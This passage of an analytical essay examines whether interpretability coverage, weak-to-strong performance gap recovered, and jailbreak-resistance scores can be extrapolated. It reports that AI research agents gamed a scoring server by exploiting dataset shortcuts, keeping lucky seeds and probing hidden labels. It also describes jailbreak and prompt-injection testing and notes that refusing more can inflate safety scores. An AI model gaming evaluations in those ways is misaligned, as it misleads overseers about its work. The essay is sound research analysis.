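This difference would matter a great deal to a forecaster. On one of the team's example prompts, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. An older design with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The new design raised the replacement score by 0.24 but completeness by only 0.02. Shorter paths probably explain most of the gap. In the graphs for another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the new design and 3.7 with the old one. With those path lengths, the chain formula gives replacement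 scores of 0.60 and 0.40. These are close to the published scores, though the match is partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

Even a small graph has too many nodes to read, so the team prunes it. In one example, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 that the default setting keeps, and 0.58 with 27. The explained share therefore depends on how many nodes a person is willing to read.

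The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, without explaining why. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to a feature that marks the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Since the fixed attention patterns don't count as errors, a graph could reach a completeness of 1 and still lack this step.

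Both scores improved as the team added features, with diminishing returns. But when the team disturbed features in the graph's version of the model and in the original, the effects diverged over successive layers. The added coverage did not make the account of how the model works more faithful, since larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and clearly worse at predicting their size.

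*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Of all these figures, this is the closest to what most people would mean by understanding, but it is also the least repeatable, because it depends on the researchers' judgment and choice of prompts. The paper adds that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

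### Why the figures do not form a series

| Measure | What 100% would mean | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron explanations | Every neuron scores at least 0.8 | GPT-2 XL | About 0.3% |
| Loss recovered | Predictions as good as with the original layer | GPT-4 | 98.2% |
| Circuit faithfulness | The circuit does one task as well as the full model | GPT-2 | −85% to 42% |
| Next-token match | Same choice as the original on selected prompts | 18-layer model | 50% |
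| Completeness | No node in the graph receives input from errors | 18-layer model | 80% (one prompt) |
| Replacement | All influence leads back to the input | 18-layer model | 61% (one prompt) |
| Satisfying insight | Researchers are satisfied on every prompt they try | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |

A straight line from the 0.3% of May 2023 to Anthropic's completeness score of March 2025 reaches 100% in September 2025. A line to the replacement score of the same month reaches 100% in June 2026, and a line to the share of prompts with satisfying insight reaches it in late 2030. The first two dates have already passed, and nobody has fully explained a language model. The dates differ by five years because the three March 2025 figures measure different things, and none of them measures the same thing as the 0.3%.

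A usable series would need the same measure, ablation and prompts for each successive model. Anthropic's scores could become such a series, but comparable figures for newer models are hard to find. The scores show how coverage varies with dictionary size, but they don't yet show how it changes over time.

### Tests with nothing to explain

Even a consistent series could mislead if a method scores well on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a public family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, in one version keeping the trained vectors that represent each token and in another replacing those too. They also used the models' weights from before training. For each version, they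 trained sparse autoencoders and had a language model describe 100 dictionary items per autoencoder. The score was how well a language model could use the descriptions to tell tokens that activate an item from tokens that don't.

The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model and were more clearly separated in the smaller ones. A control that replaced every token with fresh random noise each time it occurred scored close to chance. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control, so a higher average score in larger models is weak evidence that the explanations capture more of what the models learned in training.

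A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it is reading. Many of its dictionary items respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "tasks", which is easy to describe. In trained models, items from later layers respond to a wider range of words, but the automatic score doesn't count this range in an item's favour. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show whether autoencoders find more in trained models. They cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

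Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One variant fixed the dictionary items as random directions. Another let each item move a little, but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third variant fixed at random the patterns to which each item responds. The main tests used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

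| Test | Fully trained | Best partly random variant |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: can a model use an item's description to predict when it activates? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: does a single item identify a concept such as sentiment? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: does changing items alter one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "best variant" column somewhat overstates how well the random baselines perform. Completely random directions had a causal editing score of only about 0.56. The variant that reached 0.73 let training adjust its items, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves 36% of an item's squared length to directions that training can choose. But with the limit raised to 0.95, which leaves about 10%, the editing score was still 0.68. Full training helped on average, but the gains were small for a procedure that is supposed to discover the model's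 concepts. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3, it was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

### What a score of 0.9 means

If a method with no real understanding scores $b$, a better measure is how much of the distance from $b$ to a perfect score the real method covers:

$$s' = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

Random guessing would score 0.5 on the interpretability test, so a score of 0.90 covers 80% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. If the baseline is instead the partly random autoencoder's score of 0.87, the figure is only 23%. The same change lowers the figure for sparse probing from 44% to 10%, and the figure for causal editing is slightly negative. This baseline may be too strict, because the partly random autoencoders learned something too. A reasonable estimate for the 0.90 score is therefore somewhere between 23% and 80%.

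The lower figure is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. It would be 36% if the true scores were 0.91 and 0.86, and 8% if they were 0.89 and 0.88.

A fixed baseline changes which raw score should count as success, but not when a straight line reaches a given raw score. If the interpretability score starts at 0.90 and rises by 0.01 a year, it will reach 0.95 in 5 years. But if success means covering 95% of the distance from a baseline of 0.87 to a perfect score of 1, the raw score has to reach 0.9935, which takes more than 9 years. If the baseline rises along with the score, as it did with model size in the Pythia tests, success could take much longer.

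### What the unexplained part may contain

Several results suggest that the last 10 or 20% is more than unimportant noise. Engels and colleagues found that even the part of the autoencoder's error that looked irreducible contained information the model used. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Most of the features the autoencoders missed were rare, and a dangerous behaviour that a model seldom shows could well depend on rare features.

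Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. They think there may have been so many error nodes because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often use such prompts.

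*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the model's most likely outputs. An explanation that omits most of the computation can therefore score highly on a test that checks only the most likely next token.

An average can easily hide such gaps. If only 1% of prompts matter, the explained share can be 99% even when none of the model's behaviour on those prompts has been explained.

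People who work on these methods reply that partial coverage can still be useful. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs sometimes reveal worrying reasoning that isn't clear from the model's answers. I find this partly convincing. If researchers find a harmful mechanism and confirm it by intervening on the model, it doesn't matter much that 80% of the model remains unexplained. But failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, and the strength of that evidence depends on coverage.

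How much a partial explanation adds to other safety methods depends on which problems it catches. Suppose ordinary testing catches 80% of a model's hidden problems and reading attribution graphs catches 25%. If the two methods miss problems independently, 15% go undetected. If the graphs reveal only problems that testing also catches, 20% go undetected, and if they reveal every problem that testing misses, none do. The malware example is a reason to worry that both methods miss the same problems, since both may fail on unusual prompts. A trend in the explained share could at best predict when the 25% will rise, which is not enough to determine how many problems go undetected.

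## The performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training

Performance gap recovered (PGR) has kept the same formula since OpenAI introduced it in December 2023, whereas researchers measure the explained share in many incompatible ways. The metric concerns a problem people may someday face, supervising AI systems that are better at a task than they are. Researchers simulate this by having a small model supervise a larger one.

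### The formula

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained three models for each comparison:

1. A small model, the weak teacher, learns a task from correct answers. Its score is $w$.
2. The teacher labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. Its score is $s$.
3. Another copy of the larger model learns from correct answers. Its score, $c$, is the ceiling.

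The metric is then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the same steps and formula. If the teacher scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes. PGR is negative if the student is worse than the teacher, and above 1 if it beats the ceiling.

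A small gap between teacher and ceiling makes PGR very noisy. In the example, one more point for the student raises PGR from 0.50 to 0.55. With scores of 68, 70 and 72, PGR is also 0.50, but one more point raises it to 0.75. The other two scores contain errors as well. If each of the three has an independent standard error of $\sigma$, and $G = c - w$ is the gap, then

$$\text{SE}(\text{PGR}) \approx \frac{\sigma}{G}\sqrt{1 + \text{PGR}^2 + (1 - \text{PGR})^2}$$

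If $\sigma$ is one point and PGR is 0.5, the standard error of PGR is 0.06 for a gap of 20 points and 0.31 for a gap of 4 points. In the second case, a forecaster would need many repeated measurements to detect a rise in PGR of 0.05 a year.

A wide gap causes a different problem. The student falls short of the ceiling by

$$c - s = (1 - \text{PGR})\,G$$

At a constant PGR of 0.8, the shortfall is 2 points when the gap is 10 and 8 points when the gap is 40. Keeping the shortfall at 2 points with a gap of 40 would require a PGR of 0.95. A fixed PGR threshold therefore allows larger losses as the gap between students and teachers widens.

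An image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues shows this with real numbers. The teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, and it labelled pictures for two students:

| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 | 3.0 points |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 | 10.7 points |

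The second student is more accurate than the first, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is 11 points higher. A chart of PGR would therefore show a decline even though accuracy improved.

### OpenAI's results in 2023

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used models built like GPT-4, the largest of which had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the team turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the first move of a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. This is the closest of the three to real safety work, because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

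Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, even when they simply trained on the teacher's labels. The amount they recovered varied a great deal:

| Task | PGR with plain training | As the student grows and the teacher stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to about 0.4 or more across small gaps | Falls |
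| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stays low |

The language results suggest that the problem gets easier as models grow, while the chess results suggest that it gets harder. A forecaster can't tell from either curve which one a new task would follow. Burns and colleagues list the difference between language and reward modelling among the things they could not explain.

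They could raise PGR with fairly simple methods. The most successful one for language tasks encourages the student to trust its own judgment:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

Here $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the teacher's label, and $\hat{f}$ is the student's prediction rounded to a firm yes or no. CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty for disagreement, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's rounded prediction, up to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, training with this loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

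No method worked well on all three tasks. For chess, it helped to put two models of intermediate size between teacher and student, each teaching the next. This did little for language and nothing for reward modelling. PGR on reward modelling rose by 0.1 to 0.2 if the student first trained on the text of the chatbot replies, without seeing which ones people preferred.

PGR also depends on when training stops. When the gap between teacher and student was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes. Stopping when the student scored highest against the correct answers raised PGR by about 0.15 on language tasks compared with training to the end. A supervisor who lacks the correct answers can't identify that point, so two laboratories could report quite different values for the same method if they used different stopping rules.

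### Later evidence on the gap

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested a method that compares the teacher before and after preference training, generates answers favouring the words this training made more likely, and trains the student on those answers. Gains were larger when teacher and student were closer in size, which agrees with OpenAI's chess results. A student with 7 billion parameters, for example, gained more from a teacher of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion. Larger students also gained more overall, with bigger improvements from 3 to 7 billion parameters than from 1.5 to 3 billion.

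These gains are in win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the student's answer to a reference answer. The study measured no ceiling, so nobody can convert its results to PGR. It also found that OpenAI's confidence method made students worse than before training. The average win rate fell from 35.2% to 25.3% for one student and from 26.5% to 16.0% for the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because these students could already follow instructions, so a weaker model's answers could harm them more than OpenAI's untuned students. Still, the method may be harmful for open-ended writing even though it recovers nearly 80% of the gap on yes-or-no questions.

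Oversight may get harder as AI systems get stronger, even if the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees stays constant. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimated how often weaker systems successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. At a fixed gap, the estimated success rates ranged from 9% to 52%, and they were lower for stronger systems.

### Nine agents and a PGR of 0.97

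In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had nearly closed the gap on one task. The teacher and student were small open models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better, much like OpenAI's reward modelling. The researchers measured PGR on held-out examples, some from the same sources as the training data and some from different ones.

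Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace for training models, a shared forum for findings, and access to a server that kept the correct labels and returned the PGR of any predictions the agent submitted. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the best method scored 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

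The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score. Giving the agents a detailed workflow also hurt performance, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

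Some successful methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trains the student on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. A more elaborate method, which scored 0.78, estimates how much to trust each of the teacher's labels. It shows the untrained student the same comparison in several wordings and with the replies in both orders, then checks the student's preference against the teacher's label and uses Bayes' rule to combine the two into a corrected label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the procedure repeats twice.

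The human score of 0.23 is a weak benchmark for what people could have achieved. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, they worked 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' total. The comparison still shows that 0.23 was far from the limit of what this student could learn from this teacher.

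The team then moved the two best methods to other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on chat | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

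The 0.47 on code was still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relied on the untrained student's judgment, which was much worse on code.

The last test applied the label-correcting method to a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production training system. The data recorded which replies people found helpful. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they only had it choose between A and B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal.

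Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed. But the technical account identifies the method tested as the one that scored 0.78. The trial is evidence that a good result on small models doesn't always carry over, but it didn't test the method that scored 0.97.

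### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers had tried to remove shortcuts from the data, but the agents found several that the researchers had not predicted. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher and pick that answer. In the programming task, agents ran the code against tests to see which solutions worked. They also grouped solutions by the AI model that had written them, since some models were right more often than others.

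Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent could train the same method with many random seeds, keep the luckiest result and use that model to train the next one. It could also recover the hidden labels by changing its answer to one test question and watching the score. With 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 points, changing one answer from wrong to right raises PGR by only 0.005, but an exact score still reveals the label.

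Anthropic's researchers disqualified entries where they detected such hacks. But because they allowed unlimited submissions, the agents could also tune legitimate methods against the test set, which probably inflates the 0.97 somewhat. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed no more than about ten over hundreds of hours. The method's transfer to mathematics is better evidence that much of the improvement was real, because the agents had developed the method on chat data.

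On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on test questions from different sources, so testing on unfamiliar examples would not have caught every shortcut. Wen and colleagues recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets.

### What a trend line would have predicted

The agents took five days to reach a PGR of 0.97 on preference tasks, far sooner than a straight line through the results available before they started would have predicted. OpenAI's plain training gave a PGR of about 0.10 in December 2023, and Anthropic's researchers had reached 0.23 by April 2026. A line through those values rises by about 0.056 a year and reaches 0.97 in 2039. If the line starts instead from OpenAI's improved reward-modelling result of 0.2 to 0.3, it reaches 0.97 in the 2080s at the earliest, or slopes downwards and never does.

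These lines join results from different models and datasets, so they were poor forecasts from the start. A longer and cleaner series would probably have missed the jump too, because all its points would have come from people trying methods by hand, while the jump came from AI agents doing the research at $22 an hour. A forecaster could have plotted PGR against research hours instead of dates, but would then have had to predict when AI agents would become good enough to do the research, which can't be inferred from past PGR values.

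The same experiment also shows that a forecast can correctly predict a metric without predicting whether the technique works more broadly. A forecaster who had defined success as a PGR of 0.95 would have recorded it in April 2026, when the method passed that threshold with a 4-billion-parameter student judging chat replies. But the method's PGR on code was still 0.47, and the one trial on a production model had produced no reliable gain.

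Agents' methods can transfer better when they are developed on several benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of the user's opinions. For each kind, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at the same time. The best methods helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used, while methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they caught cheating.

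Their score has the same form as PGR, but its scale runs from the untrained model's performance to a perfect score, so its values shouldn't be plotted with PGR values. The increases in size are also modest, since even the largest, 4.7 times, is smaller than the eightfold difference between teacher and student in the Qwen experiment.

### Does a weak model resemble a human supervisor?

If a weak model is a poor stand-in for a human supervisor, PGR could reach 1 for every pair of models without making people any better at supervising more capable systems. The argument for using a weak model this way is that the supervisor doesn't have to teach the strong model anything new. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some idea of whether the code follows its instructions, and supervision only has to bring that knowledge out. Weak-to-strong experiments test whether flawed labels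 can do this, and researchers can check the result because they have the correct labels.

Much of the case against the comparison comes from Burns and colleagues themselves. Their main worry is imitation, since a student that copies its teacher perfectly has a PGR of 0. OpenAI's students were rather bad at copying, and larger students copied the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. But future systems will have trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may predict a human supervisor's mistakes very well.

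The team tested an extreme version of this by adding the teacher's answer to every question, so that the student could simply repeat it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method, although a few tasks still showed a useful gain. People won't give a model their answers this way, so the test exaggerates the danger, but it shows that the high PGR values depend on the teacher being hard for the student to imitate.

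How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of errors in its labels as well as the number. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues gave students labels with the same accuracy but different patterns of error. When the errors were random, students became much more accurate than their labels, because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. When the errors followed a pattern the student could easily learn, it improved little on its teacher. Human errors often follow patterns, such as a preference for confident or flattering answers, so PGR measured with a small model's errors may be too optimistic. Nobody can tell by how much without studying human errors directly.

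*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%, and whether each model has knowledge that the other lacks. If the gain comes from this difference in knowledge, PGR depends partly on which two models are paired, and a person paired with an AI system could do better or worse than two language models.

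Another objection is that the students' training text may have included many of the test tasks, with answers written by people. The knowledge of a system that surpasses people might be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this, since its students had never seen a label for any picture and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But people can easily recognise objects in photographs, so the experiment is only a weak test of this concern.

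OpenAI's plan also assumes that a pretrained model has no long-term goals and doesn't strategically hide what it knows. A student with such goals that hid its knowledge could score well on tasks researchers can check and behave differently on tasks they can't. Burns and colleagues propose making the experiments more realistic, for instance by having primary-school children supervise today's strongest models. That would replace the artificial teacher with a human one, and adults could still supply the correct answers. For tasks that no person can judge, there are no correct answers to train the ceiling model on, so PGR can't be calculated.

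## Resistance to jailbreaks

Unlike an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which nobody tries to increase, scores for jailbreak resistance depend on attackers as well as defences, and both keep improving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, broke the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, but needed about 40 times as much expert time for the newer one.

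### The measures in use

The easiest measure to obtain is the attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks. Testers collect attacks that have worked before, run them against a model and calculate the share that succeed.

Success within $k$ attempts allows for persistence. It is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts works.

Break time is the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. Testers can report a break time only when they succeed. If they give up after 50 hours, they know only that the break time is longer than 50 hours.

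Developers also use the first two measures for prompt injection, in which someone other than the user puts a malicious instruction in something the AI system reads while it works, such as an email or a web page.

A model can improve on all of these measures by refusing more of everything. Anthropic gives an example in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report of test results it published with the model in July 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 5 (92% versus 89%), but it completed fewer of the harmless or dual-use ones (92% versus almost 100%). A forecast of attack success therefore also needs a condition on how much legitimate work the model still does.

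### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, all 100 attempts fail with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker gets through 63% of the time.

The attempts may not be independent, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose one scenario in 100 always breaks and the other 99 never do. The average rate per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each scenario break only 1% of them. An attacker who learns from failures raises the share of scenarios broken, because later attempts are more likely to work than the first.

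Published results mostly fall below the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models for several developers. The table sets them beside figures from the Opus 5 card, including a newer Gray Swan benchmark on which Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
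|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan list | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan list | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan list | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |

The success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many scenarios attacks can break. Attacks on Opus 5 succeed at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and in computer use, where it operates a graphical interface. But the coding attacks broke 13 of 40 scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 successes in computer use came from one scenario out of 14.

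The crossing date also depends on $k$. If success means that 100 independent attempts produce a jailbreak less than 1% of the time, the jailbreak rate per attempt has to fall to about 0.01%. If that rate halves every year, it reaches 0.01% 6.6 years after it reaches 1%, the threshold for a single attempt.

### AISI's break times

The best-known trend in break time consists of two measurements. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart, only on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability on the earlier model, while breaking the later one took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks were about equally effective. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

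An increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months is a factor of 42, or 5.4 doublings, which is one doubling every 34 days. At that pace, break time would reach 40 hours (a working week) after another three months and 2,000 hours (a working year) after about nine. But the fit uses only two points, so it is not evidence that growth is exponential.

Even the size of the increase is uncertain, because each model has only one break time. If a break were equally likely to come in any minute of searching, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. Real searches are probably less erratic, which would narrow the interval, but two measurements aren't enough to estimate by how much.

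The two times also measure different kinds of work, because in the 10-minute case somebody else had already found the vulnerability and the expert had little to invent. Some of the fortyfold difference may exist only because the second model's developer had blocked known attacks. Blocking them is a real improvement, but a developer can do it only once for each attack.

Even at a single date, break times vary widely by type of request and by developer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by AISI's red-team lead, describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. AISI does not name the two models in its comparison. If they came from different developers, a tenfold difference could have appeared without any developer improving.

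AISI has tested more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Beaumont (2025), though those tests cover dangerous capabilities as well as safeguards. The published pair is thus a small selection. Computer Weekly nevertheless reported that break time had risen across multiple model generations, which suggests a much longer series.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This doesn't settle whether the extrapolation held, because the result concerns hacking rather than biology. Six hours would be rapid progress from the 10 minutes that Davies gave for requests outside biology, but no progress from the 7 hours for biology. If the biology figure is the right comparison, the extrapolation clearly failed, since five more months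 of doubling every 34 days would have taken break time past 150 hours. The posts that AISI's red team had listed by 23 November 2026 include no follow-up to the original pair.

Calendar time may be the wrong variable to extrapolate over. AISI attributes stronger safeguards mainly to companies' effort, not to more capable models. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a standard capability test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A forecaster would then have to predict how much effort each company will put into safeguards, and for which kinds of request. Developers have concentrated on biology, so the trend for biological misuse is of little use in predicting resistance to requests for help with fraud or hacking.

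### What the system cards show

Anthropic's system cards look like better material, since they report the same kind of test for several models in a row. The test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that looks for successful prompt injections. The table gives the share of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once in 200 attempts, without added safeguards. The numbers come from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, a report by the news site VentureBeat on the card for Opus 4.6, and the Opus 5 card:

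| Model | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 10.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 (2026) | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 32.5% | 7.1% |

The models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting. The coding test of Opus 4.6 may be an exception, because VentureBeat doesn't give the setting for it. A forecaster with a threshold of zero would have recorded success on computer use in November and on coding in February, but in each case a later model missed the threshold.

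Changes in the attacker may explain much of this. After Opus 4.5 reached 0% on computer use, Anthropic called the test saturated and said it would develop stronger attacks. The 78.6% for the next model may reflect a stronger attacker, a weaker model or both. By July Anthropic had also changed the coding test, tuning the attacker on an earlier set of models before using it against the new ones. If that earlier set included Opus 4.8, part of Opus 5's advantage comes from the attacker having been tuned on the older model.

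To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to run the current attacker against the old models. The July card reports such comparisons for a few recent models, and they don't show steady progress either. In a browser-use test with 129 scenarios, attackers succeeded in 81 against Opus 4.8, 71 against Mythos 5, 9 against Sonnet 5 and 11 against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 did slightly better than Opus 5, which came out later.

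The results of the July browser test aren't directly comparable with those of the November test. In November an attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered. In July the attacker had 10 attempts, in environments where the model always encountered the attack.

Anthropic has also replaced its fixed list of attacks, the older Gray Swan benchmark, because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The new list has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic now reports the success rate within 15 attempts instead of 100. On this list, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, but it tested competitors' models through their public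 services, which may include such safeguards.

OpenAI's own figures show a steeper improvement. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Astra thus failed to refuse about a fifth as many requests as Sol. OpenAI also cites internal and external jailbreak testing for its claim that Astra is much more robust. A forecaster can't put Sol's 41% failure rate on this set in the same series as its 20% on Gray Swan's list, because the two rates measure resistance to different attacks.

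Scores of zero need careful reading because the true rate may be higher. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compared this result with OpenAI's admission, the previous December, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero breaks in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, and the computer-use result of November 2025, zero in 14, with a rate of up to 19%. Both limits assume that the attacker stays the same.

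### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

In adaptive testing, attackers know the defence and adjust their attacks to it. Both of Anthropic's cards warn that testing against a fixed list of attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may withstand familiar attacks and fail against new ones. Defences for image classifiers had the same problem years earlier.

Attack success rates for Opus 4.8 vary by an order of magnitude between settings, as VentureBeat noted of the model's card. A single attempt from the fixed list succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% for Shade's attempts in coding and 31.5% for the attacks in the browser test. This isn't a clean comparison, because the tasks differ as well as the attackers.

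A fixed list of attacks is also hardest on the models used to find them. Anthropic says this is why the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others. Later models have an advantage because the attacks weren't found using them, and their developers may have had time to train against similar attacks. Scores on an old list can therefore keep improving while new attacks work as well as ever.

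Adaptive testing avoids this, but the attacker changes from one test to the next. Let $D$ be the difficulty of breaking a model, in hours of work for an attacker of fixed skill, and let $A$ be the productivity of today's attackers compared with that standard. Break time is then

$$T = \frac{D}{A}$$

If the time $T$ needed to break a defence doubles every year, the difficulty of breaking it may be doubling while attackers' productivity stays constant, or quadrupling while their productivity doubles. $T$ grows identically in both cases, although the defence improves twice as fast in the second. If a new tool then makes attackers ten times as productive, a break time of 7 hours drops to 42 minutes, although the defence is unchanged.

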